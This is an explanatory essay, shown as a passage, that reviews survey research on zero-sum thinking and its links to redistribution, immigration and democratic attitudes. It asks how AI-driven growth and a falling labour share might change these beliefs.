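# Will rapid AI-driven growth weaken or strengthen zero-sum political thinking?

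## What zero-sum thinking is and how it is measured

Zero-sum thinking is the belief that gains for some people or groups generally come at the expense of others. Social scientists study it partly because it is associated with political views. Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026) found in *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences* that Americans who hold this belief more strongly tend to favour redistribution and tighter immigration rules. Andrews Fearon, Götz and colleagues (2021) treat it in *Zero-sum mindset and its discontents* as an obstacle to progress on problems from pandemics to trade wars.

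Many writers have expected economic growth to weaken zero-sum thinking. When the economy grows, one household can have more without another having less, and people who see this around them should stop thinking of the economy as a fixed pie. If artificial intelligence speeds up growth, politics should become less zero-sum by the same reasoning.

The prediction is in dispute because AI may also change who receives income and how they get it. Dorrell explains in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* that forecasts of 20 to 30 percent growth a year assume AI will eventually do any task a person can do, better and more cheaply, which would leave employers little reason to hire people. Dorrell reports a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages can rise forever if automation is slow enough, but collapse under full automation, or even earlier if automation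 outpaces investment in new productive assets. Output would soar, and most of the gain would go to the machines' owners.

### The belief and the situation

The term "zero-sum" comes from game theory, the study of decisions in competitive settings. In a zero-sum situation, all parties' gains and losses cancel out. In a positive-sum situation the total can grow, and in a negative-sum one it shrinks. In *The psychology of zero-sum beliefs*, Davidai and Tepper (2023) stress the difference between these situations and people's beliefs about them, because people act on their beliefs whether or not the beliefs are accurate.

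If a shopper pays $30 for a shirt that is worth $45 to her and $20 to the shopkeeper, she gains $15, he gains $10, and the exchange creates $25 of value. Dividing a family cake is zero-sum because, in the example from *Asymmetries in Responses to Attitude Statements*, a bigger slice for a sibling leaves less for everyone else. *The Psychology of Negative Sum Competition in Strategic Interactions* describes a negative-sum game in which a player can type a code that earns one cent and costs the other player three, so every entry destroys two cents. Chinoy and colleagues count negative-sum beliefs as zero-sum thinking too, because in both cases one person's gain means another's loss.

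Real situations often have both positive-sum and zero-sum parts. The shirt sale is positive-sum, but haggling over the price is zero-sum, because every dollar the shopper saves is a dollar the shopkeeper doesn't get. So a person who gives zero-sum answers in a survey is not necessarily mistaken. Someone competing for a single promotion, for example, is right to say that a rival's success is their loss.

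### From limited good to the case for growth

The anthropologist George Foster gave the idea its first influential form in *Peasant Society and the Image of Limited Good* (1965). Foster worked in rural Mexico and described villagers who behaved as though land, wealth, health, friendship and honour all existed in fixed and insufficient quantities, so that one person's gain had to come out of someone else's share. Chinoy and colleagues, who start from Foster's hypothesis, list envy, witchcraft beliefs and fear of the evil eye among the signs of this belief. They also point out that it fits such a world fairly well, since one family mostly does advance at another's expense when land is finite and technology barely changes. The belief becomes a problem if people keep it after the economy has begun to grow.

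Lester Thurow, an economist at MIT, applied the term to a rich country in *The Zero-Sum Society* (1980), written after a decade of inflation and disappointing growth. Thurow argued that the United States had workable solutions to its economic problems, but that nearly all of them imposed a large loss on some group, and that its political institutions were bad at deciding who should bear the loss. His claim is more about situations than beliefs. It also weakens the simple case for growth, because the measures that produce growth can create losers who fight them.

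The fullest statement of the optimistic view is *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005), by the Harvard economist Benjamin Friedman. Friedman argued that when living standards rise for a clear majority of citizens, a society more often than not becomes more tolerant of diversity, more committed to fairness and more attached to democracy, and that this progress tends to stall when living standards stagnate. His explanation is that people judge their lives against their own past and against the lives of those around them. If most people are living better than they used to, being ahead of the neighbours matters less to them, and they have less reason to resist a newcomer's advance. Carnegie Council's *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005), which accompanied a talk Friedman gave on the book, stresses that the benefits come from growth and not simply from high income, so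 a wealthy country that stops growing is also at risk. Friedman treated the American reforms of the 1930s, which came out of a depression, as the great exception to this tendency.

The optimistic hypothesis is that rising living standards make people more tolerant of one another's gains. Sam Altman made a blunter version of this argument in *Growth and Government*, a blog post from March 2013, two years before he co-founded the AI company OpenAI. Altman reasoned that voters want their lives to improve every year, and that without growth one voter's improvement has to be another's loss, so "Democracy does not work well in a zero-sum world." The post offers thin evidence for this. It points out that the trend of US growth fell from just under 5 percent to just under 2 percent after 1950 while Congress became worse at passing budgets, but many other things changed in those decades. Altman also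 expected technology to widen the gap between rich and poor and warned that people are very sensitive to relative fairness, which is a large qualification to the case for growth.

Friedman attached a qualification as well. Friedman, in *Economic Growth and the Moral Society*, a later essay, ties the benefits to living standards that rise "broadly distributed across the population at large." To see how AI could break that condition, it helps to have the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers as pay and not to the owners of capital such as machines, buildings and software. Total pay equals the labour share multiplied by national income:

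total pay = labour share × national income

Suppose an economy's income doubles from 100 to 200 while the labour share falls from 60 to 25 percent. Workers' income falls from 60 to 50, and owners' income rises from 40 to 150. The change is positive-sum because total income has risen, but workers as a group are poorer. Total income would have had to grow 2.4 times (60 divided by 25) to keep their pay steady. A worker who says that the owners have gained and the workers have lost is correct. The worker is engaging in zero-sum thinking only if they also believe that one side's gains *generally* require the other's losses, though the experience might teach them to believe this.

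A government could tax the owners and send workers more than the 10 they had lost. Workers would then have income decoupled from work, meaning income from transfers, dividends or returns on assets instead of pay. Friedman's condition would formally hold again, because most people's living standards would be rising. But most households in the societies Friedman drew on lived from work, and it is unclear whether a government transfer affects how people see one another in the same way a raise does.

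### Three survey measures

Chinoy and colleagues built the measure that matters most for what follows. Between October 2020 and July 2023 they surveyed about 20,400 US residents online, and asked how far each agreed, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with four statements:

- Ethnic groups: if one ethnic group in the country becomes richer, other groups generally pay for it.
- Citizenship: if people without American citizenship do better economically, American citizens generally do worse.
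- Trade: if one country makes more money from international trade, the other country generally makes less.
- Income classes: if one income class becomes wealthier, this usually happens at other classes' expense.

People who gave a zero-sum answer to one question tended to do so on the others, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.57. The researchers then used principal component analysis, a technique for finding the weighted sum of several variables that captures as much as possible of the variation among respondents. If x₁ to x₄ are a person's four answers in standardised form, the score is

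s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄

All four weights came out positive and close together, between 0.40 and 0.55. The score has a variance (an eigenvalue, in the language of the method) of 2.30. Four standardised answers have a total variance of 4, so one number captures about 57 percent of the differences among respondents. Chinoy and colleagues read this as the trace of a single underlying outlook. Finally they rescaled the score to run from 0 to 1:

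zero-sum index = (s − lowest s) / (highest s − lowest s)

Someone who picks "neither agree nor disagree" four times scores 0.5, and moving one step toward agreement on every question adds 0.25. The sample average is about 0.51 and the standard deviation about 0.21, so a typical respondent sits near the middle and two people typically differ by roughly one step on each question. The statistical method matters little, since a plain average of the four answers gives virtually identical results. A more serious concern is that agreement with each of the four statements counts as zero-sum, so people who tend to agree with any survey statement will look zero-sum. The researchers checked for this by trying other wordings, and their core results held.

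For comparisons across countries, Chinoy and colleagues had only one relevant question, from the World Values Survey (WVS), a repeated survey of many countries. Respondents place themselves on a ten-point scale. At one end is the view that nobody gets rich without taking from others, and at the other is the view that wealth can increase until all have enough. About 192,000 people in 72 countries have answered it. When Chinoy and colleagues put the same question to 8,801 of their American respondents, the answers correlated with the zero-sum index at only 0.18, which means the two measures share about 3 percent of their variation.

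The researchers still regard the WVS question as a reasonable measure, and the correlation is too large to be chance. But it is weak, which matters because the main international evidence on growth relies on this question. Some of the weakness must come from the ordinary noise of a single question. Some may arise because the two ends of the scale are not really opposites. A person can believe both that wealth can grow enough for everyone and that the people getting rich now are doing so at others' expense. That combination could become common in an AI boom, and respondents can't express it on this scale.

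Psychologists have their own eight-item scale, the Belief in a Zero-Sum Game scale. One item is "Life is so devised that when somebody gains, others have to lose." Boski, Różycka and Wojciszke gave the scale to students in 37 countries (*Wiara w gre o sumie zerowej jako aksjomat spoleczny*, Polish for "Zero-sum game belief as a social axiom"). Różycka-Tran, Alessandri and colleagues (2018) summarise the work in 37 nations, which covered 6,138 people, in *A test of construct isomorphism of the Belief in a Zero-Sum Game*. They report that people who scored high trusted others less, had lower self-esteem and placed themselves lower on the economic ladder, and that scores were higher in poorer and more collectivist countries.

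Różycka-Tran and colleagues then pooled data from 11,368 students in 43 countries. They found that the eight items relate to one another in the same way among individuals as among national averages, which gives some support for comparing countries. The overall mean was 3.66 on a seven-point scale. Czech students had the lowest mean (2.89), and American students were below average (3.30). Taiwan had the highest mean (4.34), and Singapore (3.99) and South Korea (3.93) were also above average, although all three economies grew very fast in the twentieth century. Student volunteers do not represent their countries, and collectivism may account for the pattern, but it still needs explaining if fast growth is expected to dispel zero-sum thinking.

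### Seeing losers in ordinary purchases

Answers about ethnic groups or trade could simply repeat political slogans. *Psychological Underpinnings of Zero-Sum Thinking* (Johnson, Zhang and Keil, 2018) used nonpolitical questions about shopping instead. The researchers recruited 100 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and kept the 86 who passed the check questions. Each participant read descriptions of four purchases of goods, four purchases of services and four barters, all voluntary. They then rated how much worse or better off each exchange had left each party, on a scale from −5 to 5.

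Economists would expect both sides to benefit from nearly every exchange, because people rarely agree to a trade that makes them worse off. But 88 percent of the 86 participants judged at least one of the twelve exchanges to have produced no total gain, and 94 percent thought that at least one person had failed to benefit. *The Psychology of Win–Win Denial* (Tupy, 2026) reports that in the later journal version of the work, participants judged 55.4 percent of the purchases, but only 30.2 percent of the barters, to be good for both sides. In the supplement to that version, *Win–Win Denial* (2021), 53.5 percent of participants thought both sides won in the sale of a $30 shirt, while 38.4 percent thought the seller won and the buyer lost. For a $33,000 Toyota, the average rating was 3.09 for the seller and −0.02 for the buyer.

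Participants saw buyers as losers about five times as often as sellers. Johnson and colleagues attribute this to an intuition that money is wealth, so whoever hands over money must have lost something. The results for barter, where no money changes hands, fit this explanation: in 36.9 percent of cases, participants thought neither side had gained. A second cause is that people fail to consider why the buyer bought. When the researchers added even an uninformative reason, such as "because she wanted the shirt," the share of participants who saw at least one exchange without a total gain fell from 88 to 39 percent.

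Many participants did see both sides gain, but Johnson and colleagues argue, in a passage reprinted by Econlib, that the right benchmark is close to 100 percent, not chance. That is fair, though some doubts about mutual gain may be reasonable, since real buyers do get cheated and usually know less about a used car than the dealer does. Zero-sum thinking is also narrower than denying that a trade helps both parties. It is the belief that one party's gain is the other's loss, which describes just under 30 percent of the judgements about purchases. Judging that nobody gained from a barter does not fit that definition.

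The finding has held up with different wording, and newer work extends it. In *Losers and winners*, Jauernig and Brea Martínez-Collado (2026) asked Americans about sales of kidneys, surrogacy and sex work as well as ordinary goods, and found that respondents mostly assumed one party gained at the other's expense in both. All these participants lived in one of the richest societies in history, so two centuries of growth had evidently not removed the intuition. Yet half a sentence about the buyer's wishes suppressed much of it. Zero-sum thinking seems to be partly a settled view of the world and partly a default when nothing prompts people to think further.

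### Left and right are zero-sum about different things

Davidai and Ongis (2019), in *The politics of zero-sum thinking*, doubt that people have a general tendency to see the world as zero-sum, which is the assumption behind a single index. In six studies with 3,223 participants, they found that American liberals and conservatives were both zero-sum, but about different matters. Conservatives gave more zero-sum answers about changes that challenge the existing order, such as immigrants getting richer, while liberals gave more such answers about arrangements that preserve it, such as the rich getting richer.

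In five of the studies, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the two kinds of statement. The table gives the correlation between conservatism and zero-sum answers, so a negative number means liberals gave more zero-sum answers than conservatives.

| Statements that preserve the existing order | Correlation | Statements that challenge it | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The distribution of wealth | −0.27 | Gender and race relations | 0.61 |
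| Pro-business policies | −0.44 | Pro-immigration policies | 0.35 |
| Gains by the rich | −0.46 | Gains by immigrants | 0.27 |
| Advantages for white Americans | −0.33 | Advances by black Americans | 0.35 |
| Employers' profits | −0.17 (not significant) | Employees' wage demands | 0.44 |

The last two rows are the most telling because the topic stays the same and only the direction changes. One item was that easier college admission for black students makes admission harder for white students, and the other reversed the groups. Davidai and Ongis conclude that people make zero-sum arguments when these support what they already believe. Loyalty to the group that stands to lose might produce much the same pattern, and the studies do not fully separate such loyalty from a defence of the status quo. Ideology also does not determine how any one person responds, since 43 percent of conservatives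 and 26 percent of liberals did not fit the pattern expected of their side.

Chinoy and colleagues also find that Democrats score higher on the ethnic, trade and income questions, and Republicans on the citizenship question. The researchers combine the four questions so that these leanings partly cancel and the index captures the general tendency. People can have both a general zero-sum tendency and zero-sum beliefs about particular issues, and Davidai and Tepper suggest that the two reinforce each other. But because the leanings cancel, the index could miss some of AI's effects. If voters on the left came to see AI companies' wealth as taken from workers, while voters on the right became less worried about immigrants because jobs no longer seemed the issue, the average score might hardly move even though politics had changed a great deal.

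The wording of the questions also matters. The ethnic question in the index mentions "one ethnic group" without saying which, so respondents can each picture a different group. When Davidai and Ongis named the group, conservatives were more zero-sum about advances by black Americans, and liberals were more zero-sum about advantages for white Americans. Chinoy and colleagues left the group unnamed and found Democrats more zero-sum. The income question doesn't specify a group either. A respondent in 2021 may have pictured bankers or landlords, and one who answers it today may well picture the owners of AI companies.

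## What zero-sum beliefs predict about redistribution, immigration and democracy

AI's effect on zero-sum thinking will change politics only if that thinking affects people's political views. The best evidence on this comes from the American survey that Chinoy and colleagues ran in seven waves. Respondents who thought in more zero-sum terms consistently tended to favour redistribution and tighter immigration rules, but most of the differences were modest. There is much less evidence on whether zero-sum thinking also weakens people's commitment to democracy.

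### How much policy views differ

To compare people with more and less zero-sum views, the researchers estimated the regression

Y = α + β × (zero-sum index) + controls + error

Y is a person's score on a policy scale from 0 to 1, and α is a separate baseline for each US state. The coefficient β is the expected difference in Y between two otherwise similar people, one at the bottom of the zero-sum index and one at the top. The simplest version controls for age, gender, birth in the United States and survey wave. A second adds race, household income, education and party. A third, possible only in the last three waves, adds other beliefs that might explain the same policy views, such as whether luck matters more than effort, how easily poor children can rise, how much one can trust other people or the government, and how important tradition and religion are. Zero-sum thinking was still related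 to policy views in all three versions.

*Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of U.S. Political Differences*, by Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues, uses four policy scales, which are described in its appendix. The redistribution scale combines six questions, including ones on universal health care, income support for the poor and whether the rich pay too little tax. The other scales have two questions each. The gender scale covers discrimination against women and preference for women in hiring. The race scale covers whether racism is a problem and whether slavery still makes it hard for Black Americans to escape poverty. The abstract lists race-based affirmative action among the policies that zero-sum respondents favour, but neither race question is about a policy.

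The immigration scale is the weakest of the four. It combines opposition to more immigration with the view that being born in the United States is important for being American, and answers to the two questions correlate at only about 0.19. Such noise usually makes a relationship look weaker than it is, so the immigration results may understate the link with zero-sum beliefs.

The table gives β for several groups, controlling for income, education, party and other variables. The last column uses a version of the index that omits the question closest to the policy. For redistribution, for example, it omits the question about income classes.

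| Policy scale and group | Full index | Closest question dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Redistribution, household income under $25,000 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Redistribution, household income of $100,000 or more | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Awareness of racism, Black respondents | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Awareness of racism, white respondents | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Gender equality, women | 0.22 | no close question |
| Gender equality, men | 0.36 | no close question |
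| Opposition to immigration, families in the US for three generations | 0.17 | 0.07 |

Beliefs are unlikely to move from one end of the index to the other, so a smaller change is more informative. Suppose AI-driven growth lowered the average American's score by 0.1, about half a standard deviation and a big shift in public opinion. Support for redistribution would fall by only 0.01 to 0.02 on its scale from 0 to 1, even if the whole relationship were causal.

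That calculation may be too low because the regressions hold party constant. If zero-sum thinking also influences which party people join, the regressions leave out part of its effect. When Chinoy and colleagues put all the beliefs on a common scale, zero-sum thinking generally predicted policy views better than beliefs about luck, mobility, trust or tradition did. Party was a stronger predictor. With only basic controls, people one standard deviation more Democratic scored half a standard deviation higher on support for redistribution.

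### Why the same belief can point left and right

Chinoy and colleagues propose three ways zero-sum thinking could affect policy views. People who think that one group's gains harm another may want the government to correct the harm. They may also think it unfair to get rich by taking from others, whatever the final distribution. Finally, self-interest may lead them to favour whichever policy helps their own group.

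A US-born warehouse worker who thinks that other people's gains generally come at the expense of people like her would have all three motives for taxing shareholders more, which is a left-wing position. The same belief would lead her to think that immigrants' success costs citizens money, so self-interest would favour tighter immigration rules, which is a right-wing position. The other two motives can point the same way, but they are weaker if she sees immigrants as poorer than herself and is reluctant to make them worse off. Chinoy and colleagues therefore expected zero-sum beliefs to have a weaker link with immigration views, and in their main comparison this link was the smallest of the four.

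For taxes, the researchers turned the argument into a model of the top tax rate that a person would want:

t = (1 − g + a × r) / (1 − g + a × e)

Here g is how much the person values an extra dollar for a top earner compared with a dollar for the average citizen. r increases with the share of top incomes the person thinks is taken from others, and with how much they think low taxes encourage this taking. e measures how much top earners' incomes respond to the tax rate, and a describes how top incomes are spread out. If people above the top-tax threshold earn twice the threshold on average, a equals 2.

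With illustrative values of a = 2 and e = 0.5, someone who sees nothing zero-sum about high incomes (r = 0) and values a top earner's dollar half as much as an average person's (g = 0.5) wants a top rate of 0.5 / 1.5, or 33 percent. If they come to believe that top earners take from others, so that r = 0.2, their preferred rate rises to 0.9 / 1.5, or 60 percent, because they want to correct a harm. If they also consider such income undeserved and lower g to 0.2, the rate rises to 67 percent. A top earner who cares only about their own income would want a rate of zero, even if they believed it came at others' expense.

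In the model, people can also support redistribution without any zero-sum belief. The first person in the example wants a 33 percent rate only because they think a dollar does more good in an ordinary household than in a rich one.

Self-interest does not explain the survey results well. As the table shows, zero-sum thinking predicts support for redistribution more strongly among people with high incomes than among the poor. It also predicts support for gender equality more strongly among men, and awareness of racism more strongly among white respondents. Even among immigrants, it predicts opposition to immigration, with no clear difference between them and other respondents. The income pattern may arise because poor people have a reason to want redistribution whatever they think about the economy, so the belief makes less difference to them. The results don't show whether people want to correct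 a harm or object to unfair gains, since both motives lead to the same policies.

### Divisions within the parties

Zero-sum thinking does not divide neatly by party, since it can favor left-wing positions on one issue and right-wing positions on another. Democrats score somewhat higher than Republicans on average, but both parties have many members at every level of the index. The Argument's *How scarcity politics eats liberalism* correctly reports which party scores higher, while Reason's *The Origins and Influence of Zero-Sum Thinking*, a post by the libertarian law professor Ilya Somin, wrongly describes Republicans as slightly more zero-sum.

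Zero-sum beliefs are better at predicting who departs from their party's usual position. Among about 5,800 Republicans, the most zero-sum scored 0.40 higher on support for redistribution than the least zero-sum, on a scale where the average Republican scored 0.47. That difference is about twice the one among rich Americans in general, and it was still 0.34 without the question about income classes. Among about 8,200 Democrats, the most zero-sum scored 0.21 higher on opposition to immigration, or 0.11 higher without the question about non-citizens. Zero-sum beliefs predicted much less where they agreed with the party line, as with Republicans' views on immigration.

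About 8 percent of the Democrats in the survey said they had voted for Donald Trump in 2016. When Chinoy and colleagues divided Democrats into quarters by zero-sum score, the top quarter had voted for Trump at a disproportionately high rate, among both moderate and strong Democrats. In a regression with demographic controls, the most zero-sum Democrats were 15 percentage points more likely to have voted for him than the least zero-sum. A difference of one standard deviation on the index would therefore mean about 3 points, which is large relative to the 8 percent average. The American Economic Association's *How a win–lose mindset affects political and policy preferences* (2026) notes that Trump's rhetoric set immigrants against native-born citizens and China against the United States, which might appeal to zero-sum thinkers of any party.

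Among Republicans, the zero-sum index did not significantly predict a Trump vote, perhaps because party loyalty already explained most of their votes. The result for Democrats calls for some caution because the researchers asked about party membership four to seven years after the election, so some of these Trump voters may have become Democrats after voting. Others may have misremembered their vote.

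An increase in zero-sum thinking would probably make more Republicans sympathetic to redistribution and more Democrats sceptical of immigration, so it would not simply help one party. A candidate who combined the two positions could gain support from voters in both parties.

### The pattern in other countries

Chinoy and colleagues used the WVS question about getting rich at others' expense to check whether the same relationships hold outside the United States. Across 72 countries, people who gave more zero-sum answers placed themselves slightly further to the left. The most zero-sum answer was associated with a position about half a point further left on a ten-point scale than the least zero-sum answer.

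Respondents with more zero-sum beliefs were also more likely to say that incomes should be more equal and that the government should do more to provide for everyone. They were more likely to want to keep out foreign workers and to name immigrants as a group they would not want as neighbours. All four relationships held after controlling for income, education, region and political leaning, and they changed little after also controlling for beliefs about luck, tradition and trust.

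The links with redistribution were stronger than those with immigration, which is unsurprising because the WVS question is about getting rich. Someone who thinks the rich got their money at others' expense is already close to saying that incomes should be more equal. The WVS question does not mention immigrants, so the immigration results are the more impressive half of the replication. The question about neighbours is the only one of the four that measures personal hostility rather than a policy preference.

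### Does the belief cause the policy views?

All these results are correlations, and the policy views could be causing the zero-sum beliefs. People who want to tax the rich have a reason to agree that the rich gain at others' expense, and the experiments by Davidai and Ongis suggest that this happens. A third factor, such as a history of unfair treatment, could also cause both.

Similar wording is another concern, because the belief that citizens lose when non-citizens gain is hard to separate from opposition to immigration. A good test is to drop the closest question from the index. In the main comparison, this cut the coefficients by about half, but they remained clearly positive, so some of the original relationship was probably just overlap. But the shorter index is also a noisier measure of people's general outlook, so it may understate the relationship, while the full index probably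 overstates it. The result for poor Americans weakens most, with their coefficient on redistribution falling from 0.13 to 0.04.

People's views about international trade and non-citizens help to predict whether they want the government to redistribute income, although neither topic has much to do with taxing the rich. The relationship is therefore hard to explain as people answering the same question twice. A general outlook connecting these views is more plausible as a result, though the relationship doesn't show whether the outlook or the policy views came first.

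To rule out a general tendency to agree with survey statements, the researchers had respondents in the last two waves choose between pairs of opposing statements, such as whether the rich created most of their wealth or took it from others. The policy results held, and they also held when the researchers applied strict attention checks and dropped 52 percent of the sample. Zero-sum respondents also supported defence spending more, which none of the three motives obviously predicts, and the researchers leave the explanation to future work.

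In the final wave, about 3,000 respondents faced questions with real consequences. Half chose to give part of a possible $1,000 lottery prize to racial justice organisations, and 80 percent supported a petition for Congress to raise taxes on high-income families. Donors scored 0.03 higher on the zero-sum index than non-donors, and supporters of the petition scored 0.12 higher than opponents. So the answers reflect something that people are prepared to act on. However, the petition's statement that the wealthiest "keep getting richer while working families struggle" is itself close to zero-sum. None of these tests dealt with immigration.

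In the Reason post, Somin calls zero-sum thinking a "major determinant" of support for redistribution, which goes further than the evidence. He praises the research highly but thinks that most zero-sum assumptions are wrong and that zero-sum situations usually arise only because of bad government policies. His example is housing, where newcomers and existing residents compete for a fixed number of homes if zoning rules stop anyone from building more.

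Somin also argues that immigration should reduce support for the welfare state, because immigrants and their children think in less zero-sum terms. Going by the survey's numbers, this effect would be tiny. Immigrants score about 0.04 lower on the zero-sum index than comparable Americans, and the largest coefficient for redistribution in the table is 0.20. Multiplying the two gives a difference in support for redistribution of 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, even if the relationship is entirely causal. Somin does warn against overstating the point, because recent immigrants vote less than other citizens.

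### Supporting redistribution is not a mistake

The survey gives no reason to treat the policies that zero-sum thinkers favour as mistakes, despite Somin's criticism. One of the questions with real stakes offered respondents a chance to win $1,000 if they correctly said whether "some" or "none" of the rise in the top 1 percent's income had come at the expense of the poorest half of Americans. Chinoy and colleagues counted "some" as correct, based on an academic study, and 85 percent of respondents chose it. Those who did scored 0.10 higher on the zero-sum index than those who did not. On this question, at least, the more zero-sum respondents were more often right by the researchers' standard.

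Even critics of zero-sum thinking accept that it is sometimes accurate. The Washington Examiner's *The Left must quit its zero-sum thinking* rejects it for the economy as a whole but points out that a college with 1,000 places can't admit one more applicant without turning another away. On the other side, Liberal Currents' *Who's Really Zero-Sum?* objects to the standard accusation that people on the left want redistribution because they don't understand growth or envy the rich. The survey can't settle that argument because it measures whether people hold a belief, not whether they have good reasons for it.

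Likewise, more support for redistribution during AI-driven growth would not by itself show that people had become hostile to one another or that growth had made politics worse. If the owners of AI systems came to receive most of an economy's income, a voter could support taxing them because the money would do more good elsewhere, or because wages had in fact fallen as profits rose.

### Commitment to democracy

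People with anti-pluralist attitudes deny their rivals a legitimate place in politics or reject the institutions that protect those rivals, whereas people who want higher taxes or less immigration can pursue these goals by winning elections. Chinoy and colleagues did not measure anti-pluralist attitudes. The main evidence comes from Andrews Fearon and colleagues. They reason that citizens who see politics as zero-sum will care more about defeating the other side than about keeping the rules fair.

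Their measure of zero-sum thinking differs from the index. They began with the eight-item Belief in a Zero-Sum Game scale, which has three items about economics and five about life in general. People agreed much more with the economic items, so they treated the two sets as related but separate beliefs and used only the general items, later adding two worded in the opposite direction. Their results therefore describe people who see life in general as zero-sum, and may not apply to people who think only that the rich gain at others' expense.

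In one study, 821 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk chose the political group they identified with most and the one they identified with least. They then rated 22 ways in which a member of their own side might treat an opponent, from working together on a problem to sending an anonymous threat. After controls for sex, income, age and education, people whose mindset was one standard deviation more zero-sum were 0.35 standard deviations more supportive of hostile behaviour. People with a stronger zero-sum mindset also had a stronger preference for a society in which some groups dominate others.

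In a second study, of 150 Republicans and 150 Democrats, more zero-sum respondents were less willing to defend their opponents' right to vote, less inclined to put the democratic process above their own side's goals, and more willing to accept that violence is sometimes necessary in politics. These relationships remained after the researchers controlled for political orientation, sex, age, income and education.

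The third study, of 455 Americans, examined what might explain the link. A stronger zero-sum mindset went with a weaker commitment to voting rights (a standardised coefficient of −0.34), as did valuing winning above democracy (−0.51). Andrews Fearon and colleagues estimated the path from the zero-sum mindset through the desire to win to commitment to voting rights at −0.17, and concluded that this desire explains part of the relationship. A similar analysis found that people with a zero-sum mindset were more hostile to opponents partly because they saw the relationship between the parties as zero-sum.

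This explanation is plausible, but the study can't establish it. Participants answered all the questions in one sitting of about seven minutes, so the data can't show which attitude came first. Someone who already wants to crush the other party may come to see life as zero-sum. The questions also overlap in wording. Valuing victory over democracy is nearly the same as being willing to restrict opponents' voting rights, so a strong correlation between them is to be expected. Chinoy and colleagues were able to drop the closest question and see what remained, but the analysis here includes no comparable test.

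The results are also narrower than summaries of them suggest. All three studies described here used American participants, and they measured willingness to respect democratic rules more than trust in institutions. Chinoy and colleagues, however, cite the work as linking zero-sum thinking to distrust of democratic institutions in both the United States and the United Kingdom. The study that followed did use 199 UK residents, but they took part in an exercise about money.

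The British participants imagined that their group had received £100 and could keep it or put some or all of it into a common pot. The pot would grow by half, and their group would share it equally with another group. Keeping everything would leave their group with £100 and the other with nothing, while contributing everything would leave each with £75. Participants who thought in more zero-sum terms contributed less (a standardised coefficient of −0.18). This fits the idea that zero-sum thinking discourages cooperation, but keeping the money was also the best choice for a group that cared only about its own income in that round. The result is weak evidence of how participants would respond to losing an election.

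Comparisons between countries are consistent with the American studies. Andrews Fearon and colleagues report that Różycka-Tran and co-workers, who studied 37 countries, found less civil liberty, less pluralism and worse-functioning governments where zero-sum beliefs were stronger. But bad government could easily be the cause of those beliefs. Where officials give jobs and contracts to their friends, one family's success often does come at another's expense.

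In the larger American survey, Chinoy and colleagues found that people with higher zero-sum scores trusted the government slightly more, with a correlation of 0.19, and were neither more nor less trusting of other people. This counts against the idea that zero-sum thinking turns people against institutions in general. It is consistent with the studies of voting rights, since someone can trust the government and still want to keep opponents from voting.

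The Argument's essay predicts that people who see every new opportunity for others as a loss will oppose immigration, trade and new housing, and eventually basic rights for outsiders. A survey of 20,400 Americans and data on 72 countries support the claim about immigration. The claim about basic rights rests mainly on correlations among fewer than 1,600 Americans who took short online surveys. If AI made people more zero-sum, we could reasonably expect them to support more redistribution and tighter borders. A weaker commitment to democracy is also a serious possibility, but researchers have not yet tested it well.

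## How growth in early life relates to zero-sum beliefs

Young Americans think in more zero-sum terms than older ones. Chinoy and colleagues believe that slower growth during young people's childhoods helps explain the gap. To support this, they compare American birth cohorts and analyze survey answers from many countries. The international analysis is the best evidence so far that growth itself weakens zero-sum thinking, but the relationship it finds is small.

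### Younger and older Americans

The researchers grouped their American respondents into five-year birth cohorts and compared each cohort's average zero-sum index with income growth over its first 20 years of life. Before 1970, when someone born in 1945 was growing up, the income of the poorer half of Americans grew by between 12 and 88 percent a decade. Since then, including the years when someone born in 1985 was growing up, the change per decade has ranged from a 5 percent fall to a 14 percent rise. Cohorts that grew up with less growth have higher average zero-sum scores. The difference between age groups was even larger among the most attentive respondents, so careless answers from young people don't explain it.

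Chinoy and colleagues used the pretax income of the bottom 50 percent instead of average income, because gains by the top 1 percent, or even the top 0.1 percent, can raise the average while most people's incomes don't grow. The graph looked similar when they used the bottom 90 percent.

The choice of measure matters a great deal for AI. In an economy of ten households, suppose five earn 20 each, four earn 50 and one earns 200. If AI doubled the top household's income and changed nothing else, average income would rise from 50 to 70, or by 40 percent, but the poorer half would gain nothing. By the measure in the American comparison, the children in those five households would be growing up in stagnation, so we would have no reason to expect them to become less zero-sum. The measure also counts income before taxes and most government transfers, so we can't use it to predict how children would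 see the world if their parents lived well on a public dividend.

Co-author Stefanie Stantcheva discussed this condition in *The Roots of Our Zero-Sum Moment* (2026), an interview with the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank. She said people need to see "many people doing well, not just a select few" to believe that everyone can gain. She made a similar point about innovation, which enlarges the economy but may leave most of the gains with a few individuals unless policy spreads them. This is plausible, but the published comparison does not test average growth against growth for the poorer half. The researchers chose growth for the poorer half because it better describes most people's experience.

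A larger problem is that the American data can't separate the effect of growing up in a slow economy from the effect of being young. All the respondents answered between 2020 and 2023, so anyone born in 1985 was in their thirties. People may become less zero-sum as they buy homes, gain seniority and stop competing for their first job. In the EIG interview, Stantcheva calls the pattern "very much a generational effect," and her interviewer concludes that today's young people are more zero-sum than their elders were at the same age. The American survey can't establish that, since nobody asked the older generation its four questions when they were young. Chinoy and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their article.

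The comparison also covers only about a dozen birth cohorts. Growth fell over the period and zero-sum scores rose, but inequality, house prices, time spent online and many other things rose too. Any of these would correlate with the scores about as well as growth does.

### Comparing generations in many countries

Comparing countries with different growth histories can help separate the effect of being young from the effect of slow growth in childhood. If youth itself makes people zero-sum, the young will be more zero-sum than the old everywhere. If slow growth in childhood is responsible, the young will be more zero-sum than the old in a rich country where growth has slowed, and less zero-sum in a poorer one where it has accelerated. Stantcheva told EIG that the age pattern reverses in emerging and lower-income countries where conditions have improved.

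To estimate the relationship, Chinoy and colleagues used the WVS question about whether people can only get rich at others' expense. Their equation is

Z = α(country, wave) + α(birth year) + β × G + controls + error

Z is a respondent's answer, rescaled to between 0 and 1, with higher values being more zero-sum. G is formative-years growth, the average yearly growth of income per person in the respondent's country over their first 20 years of life. The controls are age, age squared, gender and the interactions between them.

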